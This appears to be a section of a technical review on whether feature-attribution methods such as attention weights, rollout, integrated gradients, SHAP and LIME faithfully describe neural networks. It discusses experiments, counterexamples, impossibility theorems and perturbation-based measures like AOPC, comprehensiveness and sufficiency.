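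In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) intervened less drastically on attention weights. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and left the vectors unchanged. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink to a size that never occurred in the classifier's training. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. Most of the results they discuss come from networks that apply attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith altered only the final attention layer.

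Serrano and Smith compared removing the largest attention weight with removing another chosen at random. Removing the largest usually had the bigger effect, but the effects were often nearly equal even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy may explain part of this, since several sentences of a question can each reveal that it is about sports. They still found it surprising, because these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

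They also removed weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 networks whose vectors mix neighbouring words, ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision needed fewer removals than attention did for more than half of the test inputs. This test compares all the rankings by the number of removals and doesn't assume that the gradient ranking is correct, so it would also have shown if gradients were poor guides.

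Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. You can't tell from an attention weight whether a sentence supports the predicted class or another one, and removing a sentence that supports another class only strengthens the prediction. The design also doesn't measure how far either ranking is from the best one. Measuring that would require finding the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the class. An analyst could check every possible set for ten sentences, which have 1,023, but not for a hundred words, which have more than $10^{30}$.

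Serrano and Smith describe their standard as the lowest that attention might be expected to meet. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what those vectors contain, and concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

### Rollout and GlobEnc

Abnar and Zuidema extended the comparison to transformers. To support two methods, rollout and attention flow, they correlated each with blank-out scores and input gradients. Rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, and attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities. Blank-out is their form of leave-one-out, which replaces a word with the unknown-word token. The table shows Spearman's rho for their model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural.

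| Scores | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The two columns are different kinds of evidence, because blank-out is an intervention and a gradient is not. Rollout predicted the effects of replacing single tokens much better than last-layer attention did, as the rise from 0.29 to 0.71 for blank-out shows. The rise from 0.46 to 0.54 for gradients shows only that rollout agreed more closely with another attribution method.

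Raw attention from the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, comes within 0.02 of rollout on both references and needs no theory of how information propagates. Abnar and Zuidema mention that the first layer is an exception to the low correlations of raw attention, but they don't treat it as a competitor. For this model, an analyst could have predicted blank-out effects about as well from first-layer attention alone. The last layer's blank-out results also don't support their preference for flow, since rollout is ahead by 0.01. Flow leads there only on gradients, although in the third layer it also leads on blank-out, by 0.70 to 0.51.

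They also tested the scores on DistilBERT with SST-2, the two-class SST sentiment task, this time reporting only correlations with gradients, for 100 sentences. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Raw attention at the first layer had a correlation of 0.12. The standard deviation across sentences was about 0.2, so each average is uncertain by roughly 0.02 and the differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Even a large difference would not have shown whether rollout predicts the effect of changing a word in DistilBERT.

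GlobEnc tracks vector lengths instead of attention weights. Modarressi and colleagues' main evidence that it is faithful was its correlation with a version of gradient times input, which they call saliency. On BERT, the correlation was 0.77 for SST-2, 0.78 for a task about whether one sentence implies another, and 0.72 for hate speech. Ordinary rollout had correlations of −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13 on the same tasks. Rollout's correlation with a gradient-based reference on SST-2 was thus negative in this paper but slightly positive in the other, which used a different model and gradient formula.

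Modarressi and colleagues also added the network's components to their score one at a time. Using vector lengths with the residual connection, the score's correlation with gradient times input was 0.73 on SST-2. Adding the first layer normalisation lowered this to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. They conclude that the two normalisations help only as a pair, and they may be right, since the second could undo distortions from the first. But we can't tell from the correlations whether a score misdescribes BERT or merely differs from gradient times input. Ali and colleagues showed in the same year that gradient times input mishandles layer normalisation, so it is a questionable standard for testing that step.

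If saliency were a good enough standard to validate GlobEnc, an analyst could simply use saliency, which takes one backward pass for a single prediction. Modarressi and colleagues argue that gradient methods require too much computation, but the slow step in their experiments was computing gradients between every pair of hidden vectors. That took about two hours for 256 sentences, compared with five seconds for all their own scores.

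### When the references disagree

Neely and colleagues asked whether established attribution methods would pass the test that Jain and Wallace had set for attention. They compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. LIME makes many copies of the input, here 1,000, masks different words in them, and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs. For attention scores, Neely and colleagues used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for a BiLSTM. They used two film-review datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs, with 500 test inputs for each of three separately trained copies of a model.

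The BiLSTM's results on film reviews matched the pattern from 2019. The five attribution methods agreed with one another at taus between 0.44 and 0.97, while attention agreed with them at no more than 0.25. On sentence pairs, the attribution methods also agreed less with one another. The tau between LIME and integrated gradients, for instance, fell from 0.65 on full film reviews to 0.21 on pairs of questions from Quora.

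On DistilBERT, the methods no longer generally agreed. Apart from two pairs of closely related methods (integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP), no two methods had an average tau above 0.29 on any dataset, and the lowest average was 0.003. The table shows how well each method agreed with DeepLIFT.

| Agreement with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
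|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

On all five datasets, DeepLIFT agreed better with attention rollout than with any method except one related to it. With DeepLIFT as the reference, rollout would therefore rank above integrated gradients and LIME. With LIME as the reference on SST-2, integrated gradients would rank above rollout, with agreement of 0.29 against 0.14. Jain and Wallace's two references usually agreed with each other, but on a transformer the choice of reference can decide the result.

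Neely and colleagues draw the right conclusion about rank correlation, but they recommend replacing it with human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests, and human intuition can establish only plausibility. They also argue that people may not know how to rank most words in a review, or which of two contradictory words matters more, which undermines their advice because it relies on those judgements. Their plan to use artificial data in future work, with one correct ranking for each input, is more promising.

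Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human experiments using only tasks on which attention correlates well with other measures of feature importance. They tested whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even in these cases, which were the most favourable to it. High agreement between rankings therefore didn't ensure that explanations were useful to people, though measuring trust and reliance can't establish whether the weights were faithful.

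### Measuring agreement and effects together

Some recent work keeps the correlation but replaces the second attribution method with measured effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, defines intervention-effect agreement as the correlation between a method's scores and the effects of intervening on the same components. It adds effect-size error, the average absolute difference between score and effect. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 10, 20 and 30, but they are wrong by 18 on average. Sarpong and Commey report that applied papers read a score as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit, which a high correlation doesn't justify.

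*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this kind of test to FLUX.1, an image-generation model. Its method graphs how strongly internal features influence one another. For each target, the test takes the top 30 features in the graph, ablates one at a time in the original model, and correlates the predicted influence on the others with the measured change. It discards pairs for which both values are practically zero, so they can't inflate the correlation. For targets in the part of the model that processes text, predictions of weak or moderate influence were less reliable than predictions of strong influence.

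Xie and Al-Moubayed measured ranking agreement and intervention effects in the same experiment, for features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They steered the model by raising one feature's activation at the last token, by an amount scaled to its usual activation, and measured the effect as the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They correlated the absolute values of the scores and effects to test importance, and the signed values to test direction. The table shows the results for their non-linear probe.

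| | Correlation with SHAP's ranking | Correlation with steering effects, importance | Correlation with steering effects, direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other even better, at 0.80. After correction for the number of tests, the importance correlations remained significant for SHAP and integrated gradients but not for gradient times input, and no correlation for direction was significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token instead of the last one, no correlation for this probe remained significant after the correction.

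The averages behind these scores explain some of the failure. Xie and Al-Moubayed gave each feature its mean signed score over 2,000 test sentences. On a linear probe, which they also tested, all three methods then reduce to

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{test}} - \bar{x}_j^{\,\text{background}})$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, and the two averages are the feature's mean activation in the test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the averages differ only by chance, and with larger samples every score would approach zero. The sign of $\Phi_j$ depends heavily on which sentences happened to be in the samples. The weight $w_j$ alone doesn't have this problem, and it correlated with the direction of the effects at 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the attribution scores.

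The non-linear probe complicates the formula, but its scores use the same samples and probably contain much of the same noise. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it first appears, but a better demonstration of why agreement misleads, because random variation in a shared background sample can make different methods produce similar rankings. Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In a separate test that ablated features in 100 sentences, SHAP scores for the single sentence predicted direction better than the averages did in 86% to 92% of cases, but their mean correlation with the signed effects was never above 0.15.

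Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to check whether their set-up could detect a known cause. They made 100 pairs by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence, and another 100 by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then tested whether attribution scores could separate the features that the edit had changed from randomly chosen others. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

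SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted words but only 0.520 for deleted ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect. Another possibility is that the scores describe the edited sentence. A feature that responded to the deleted word may now be inactive, so neither its score nor the effect of ablating it would show that the word had determined the output before the edit.

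## Counterexamples and impossibility results

Experiments on trained networks estimate how often a method's scores predict the effects of interventions. A counterexample is a single function, network or input for which a stated claim about the scores is false. It shows only that the claim does not always hold, but it does so with certainty, and readers can usually check it by hand.

A single counterexample can refute a claim about all networks, but not a claim about typical trained ones. For example, one exception disproves the claim that a feature with a zero gradient has no effect on the output. No number of hand-built exceptions can refute the claim that words with small gradients usually have small effects in sentiment classifiers. Testing that claim requires measuring how often trained classifiers behave like the exceptions. Similarly, the two-token network, where rollout gave its highest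 score to a token that the network ignored, does not show how well rollout works on trained transformers.

Counterexamples can still guide research on typical networks. If a claim fails for some networks, researchers can narrow it by adding a condition that excludes the counterexample, such as that the output is not flat near the input. They can then check how often trained networks meet that condition.

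### Saturation

A feature with a zero gradient can still affect the output. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first table of scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues use as an example, has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

It is still true that sufficiently small changes to such a feature have almost no effect. In this example, replacing $x$ with any value of 1 or more leaves the output at 1, while replacing it with 0.5 lowers the output to 0.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output falls when $x$ is set to 0. But that score doesn't mean that slightly increasing $x$ would raise the output, so the same function is a counterexample to a common interpretation of each method's scores.

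Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must have a non-zero score. Complete methods meet this requirement because the one differing feature must account for the whole difference in output. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older methods for images, can fail it in the same way as gradients, because they send a signal back through a ReLU only if it is active at the input.

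Only special functions are exactly flat, but the probability a classifier outputs is nearly flat when the classifier is confident. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference between two classes is 0.25 when that difference is 0, and about 0.0003 when it is 8. At a difference of 8, gradients of the probability are therefore tiny for every word, including those that made the classifier confident. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this flatness, but not flat regions inside the network.

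### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues also constructed two small networks with the same output for every input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer brackets are equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are 0. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The table shows the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

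| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases keep their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, inputs receive the biases' share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input. In $f$, the input to the last ReLU goes from −1 at the baseline to 1, while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves every contribution. In $g$, the input goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions at full size. The result of relevance propagation depends on how the rule treats biases. The basic rule assigns each bias its share of the relevance and gives both networks the same scores.

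These networks show that DeepLIFT scores don't depend only on how the output responds to the inputs. Every change to the inputs has the same effect on $f$ as on $g$, so scores that differ between the networks can't equal the effect of any one input intervention on both. The product of three numbers is another counterexample of this kind, because AttnLRP's scores for it depended on the order of multiplication.

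Sundararajan and colleagues argue that methods should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Their reason is that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, which makes no reference to how the network computes it. Training might also arrive at different parameters for the same function depending on the initialisation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the related reason that scores without this property may carry information about the network's architecture.

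Information about the architecture is useful to someone who studies a network's internals, and these two networks differ internally. Doubling the hidden unit that receives $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to 4 in $f$ but only from 1 to 3 in $g$. A method that scores hidden units should therefore be free to give these two units different scores, provided that the scores predict the effect of a stated intervention on them. Different scores are harder to justify for the inputs. If an analyst reports the contribution of $x_1$ as 1.5 for one network and 2 for the other, users will expect the outputs to respond differently to $x_1$, when in fact they respond identically.

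Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, but engineers often create a pair that does when they speed up a finished network by merging a normalisation step into the weights of a neighbouring layer. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding, but scores from some propagation rules may change.

### A feature that helps without being informative

Imagine one sensor that records a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, and another that records only the disturbance:

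$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example to distinguish how a model uses a feature from what can be learned about the target from that feature. Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $s$ be the target. The feature $x_2$ alone does not help predict $s$, and $x_1$ alone fails half the time because it equals 0 whenever $s$ and $d$ have opposite signs. Together, the two features determine $s$ exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from $x_1$.

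If $s = 1$ and $d = -1$, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1. Because the model is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out all give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1 when the baseline is zero. But $x_2$ has no association with the target, so a high score does not show that a feature carries information about what the model predicts.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a serious fault. A method has their statistical association property if a non-zero score always means that the feature is associated with the target. They report that many popular methods lack this property, including LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP. Shapley values based on observation give each feature ½ at the input (0, −1), because neither feature alone changes the expected output there.

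People can draw the wrong conclusion from a high attribution score. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct for the normal rise. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from a high score for age that age affects the disease, and a doctor would be wrong to distrust the model for using a feature that doesn't affect the disease.

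However, the score of 1 for $x_2$ describes the model correctly, because setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The second row of the next table shows that this effect isn't an artefact of strange inputs.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Target $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| An analyst changes only the input $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The disturbance itself changes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

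The altered input (0, 1) occurs in the data whenever $s = -1$ and $d = 1$, and −1 is the correct output for it. Changing the disturbance in the world does not change the output, because both sensors record the change and the model subtracts it out. Haufe and colleagues write of a nearly identical model that interventions on the suppressor would not affect its output. That is true if the disturbance itself changes, but changing one input alone, which is the intervention that tests faithfulness, does affect the output.

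Wilming and colleagues also examine the pattern method, which scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here, it scores $x_1$ as 1 and $x_2$ as 0. These scores describe the associations correctly, but anyone who used them to predict interventions would wrongly expect changing $x_2$ to have no effect.

No method can recover the associations between the features and the target from the model alone. The function $x_1 - x_2$ could be the best model for data in which $x_2$ on its own is uninformative about the target, and also for data in which the features are independent and each is informative. A method that uses only the function, the input and the baseline would give the same scores in both cases.

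*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that depends statistically on the target, and reports that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present. A suppressor helps a model predict the target but does not itself depend statistically on it, so this benchmark penalizes a method for correctly reporting that a model uses one. The results are therefore evidence against using attribution scores to learn about the data, but not evidence that the scores misrepresent the model.

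A feature can be a suppressor even when its noise is only partly correlated with the noise in the feature that carries the signal. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear classifier for two features with correlated noise, where only $x_1$ carries the signal. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are widespread in real data and suggest lighting and weather in photographs as examples.

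### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

Integrated gradients and SHAP can give a non-zero score where the gradient is zero because they compare the input with a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this comparison also makes the scores unreliable for inferring how a model behaves near the input.

Their theorem applies to any method that has two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the feature scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. The second is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that the method would give it if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the form of SHAP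 that most software uses have both properties. The theorem concerns what users can infer from methods with these properties, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and then decides, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

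$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who ignores the model and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with various piecewise linear shapes farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement if the behaviour near the input is itself piecewise linear. If the class contains only linear models, the theorem does not apply, and the scores do reveal how the model behaves.

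One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0, the input 2 and $\delta$ 0.5.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ from 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(x,\, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0)$, which is 1 for all three functions. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 rejects "the output rises" with probability $p$. Specificity is then at most $1 - p$ because of $x/2$, and sensitivity is at most $p$ because of $\min(x, 3 - x)$, so their sum can't exceed 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each score in a sum of single-feature functions depends on only one function.

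A score of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, either. The function $\min(x, 2 - x)$ equals 0 at both 0 and 2, so with a baseline of 0, $x$ scores 0 at the input 2, although raising $x$ there lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis by Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the risk of death. The theorem shows that the scores alone can't support that conclusion, though it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong.

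In every row of the table, the score of 1 does equal the effect of setting $x$ to 0. The theorem concerns only changes that stay close to the input, so it doesn't rule out inferring something from the scores about the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline. When several features interact, that inference can also fail, as it did for single deletions in the earlier three-feature example.

Gradients distinguish the three functions, since their slopes at 2 are ½, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient can always be used to tell whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. For any fixed $\delta$, a network can be flat at the input and bend before the edge of the range, so the gradient provides no general guarantee either.

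A worst-case theorem does not show whether the scores usually mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered an average over simple models. For example, the slope of $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ exceeds 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score at that point is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds 4. The signs therefore disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens for about 31% of models.

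They then tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The tasks were to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they varied the feature in 20 steps by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model at each step. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

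These experiments support a claim about trained networks that the theorem alone could not. They cover only fairly small networks and changes near the input. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and few people would want an explanation of single pixels. The experiments don't measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing a word or a region of an image.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state the question precisely and then run the model on many altered inputs. For an analyst who wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the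 number of features.

### One ranking for many models

Retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
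- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

The proof also requires the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in some model and the second scores higher in another. Suppose income scores 0.6 and debt 0.4 in one credit model, and the scores swap when the model is retrained. A faithful ranking must put income first for the original model and debt first for the retrained one. A stable and complete ranking must use the same order for both, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

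The argument is valid, and the three researchers checked it with Lean, software that verifies proofs. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise. They argue that the premise holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, because swapping the features in one model then yields an equally good model with the scores swapped. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. If income predicts default clearly better than debt does, every retrained model might rank income first, even though the two are correlated.

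Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the premise seems to hold for some features in many of them. Their predictions of how far the scores diverge are less accurate. For models that add up many small decision trees, their basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the dominant feature appears in 5.26 times as many splits as its correlated partners. They measured ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

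The theorem uses "faithful" in an unusual sense, requiring the ranking to match the attribution scores whether or not the scores match the model. If a method assigned random numbers to features, a ranking by those numbers would count as perfectly faithful. The scores are also averages over a dataset rather than explanations of one output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any attribution method misdescribes a model.

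The proof still works if measured intervention effects replace the scores, but the conclusion is then less troubling. In the earlier example, two features always have the same value in the data. Suppose model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$. The models agree on all the data, but changing $x_1$ alone affects only A, and changing $x_2$ alone affects only B, so a faithful method should rank the features in opposite orders for the two models. A change in ranking after retraining is therefore not evidence that a method is unfaithful. An analyst can test whether the method is faithful by intervening on each model separately.

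Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn are different goals. For the second goal, they recommend averaging the sizes of SHAP values over many retrained models, a procedure they call DASH. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

For models A and B, the average ties $x_1$ and $x_2$. Caraker and colleagues count a tie as zero unfaithfulness because it does not order the features, but by their own definition a ranking faithful to A must put $x_1$ above $x_2$. Someone explaining a decision by model A would learn from the tie that retraining might have produced a model like B, but not that A ignores $x_2$.

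## Interventions on the input

Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating a question about the model and then running the model on altered inputs, which requires no access to the network's internals. Even a short text has too many combinations of words to test them all, so researchers alter only some of the combinations and summarise the changes in the output as one number. Four such measures are common, and the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

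### Four measures and the claims they test

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the oldest of the four. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* as a test for heat maps of images. They divide an image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, order the regions from the highest score to the lowest, and fill them one after another with random pixel values. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and the analyst stops after $L$, then

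$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

The result is then averaged over many images. A plot of the output against $k$ is called a deletion curve, and AOPC is high if the curve drops early. Some researchers instead report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. Samek and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation had a better AOPC than plain gradients and deconvolutional networks on three large image datasets.

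Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who proposed them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. Both measures evaluate a rationale $R$, which is a set of words without scores. An analyst can turn attribution scores into a rationale by taking the words with the highest scores. Let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the text without the rationale, $x_R$ the rationale alone, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

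$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the rationale should lower the output, while lower sufficiency is better because the rationale alone should preserve the output. DeYoung and colleagues offer the two measures as a starting point and say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

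Infidelity also uses the sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*. The analyst chooses a distribution of perturbations $I$, where $I_i$ is the amount to subtract from feature $i$, and computes the average squared error of the change that the scores predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

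Here $\phi_i$ is a rate per unit of change. For an input of 1 and a replacement value of 0, the rate equals an ordinary attribution score. Yeh and colleagues point out that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbations. For example, leave-one-out has zero infidelity if every perturbation removes a single feature, and any complete method has zero infidelity if the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline.

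| Measure | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| AOPC | Replacing features in the order of their scores lowers the output quickly. |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the selected features. |
| Sufficiency | The selected features can sustain the output without the others. |
| Infidelity | The scores predict how much the output changes under the chosen perturbations. |

### Why the measures conflict

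The earlier function $f = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$ outputs 1.6 at (1, 1, 1). Suppose the replacement value is zero, one explanation lists only $x_1$, and another lists only $x_3$.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 1.6 − 0 = 1.6 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |

The set $\{x_1\}$ is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing $x_1$ eliminates the product, but $\{x_3\}$ is better by sufficiency, because $x_1$ alone produces nothing. Neither measure is wrong, since the output depends more on $x_1$ but only $x_3$ can produce part of it alone.

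Changing the perturbations can reverse how attribution methods rank on infidelity. In this example, leave-one-out gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.6, while integrated gradients and Shapley values both give ½, ½ and 0.6. Leave-one-out does better when the perturbations remove one feature, with an infidelity of 0 compared with 0.17 for the other two methods. It does worse when they remove two features, with 0.33 compared with 0.17.

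AOPC has a different problem, which is that it can give its highest score to an order that misrepresents the function. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order lowers the output by a cumulative 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, for an AOPC of 0.90. Starting with $x_3$ gives 0.95, and the best order, $x_1, x_3, x_2$, gives 1.05. But the function treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, so any method that gives them equal scores can't place $x_3$ between them. A search for the fastest way to lower the output would still find this order. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite work by Wang and Wang showing that, in general, a program can optimise a deletion measure directly and produce orders that score well without reflecting how the model works.

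*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega) presents a function of four features, with three sets of scores for it. One set is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the function's output, so the conflict between the criteria doesn't depend on features that work against each other.

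Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to a gap in the usual definition of faithfulness. An explanation should accurately reflect the model's behaviour, but a list of words doesn't specify which behaviour it describes. It might mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. To build a measure, a researcher has to choose which claim to test, which altered inputs to test it with, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight measures in terms of these three choices. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for instance, both measure how far the output falls and differ only in which features the analyst removes.

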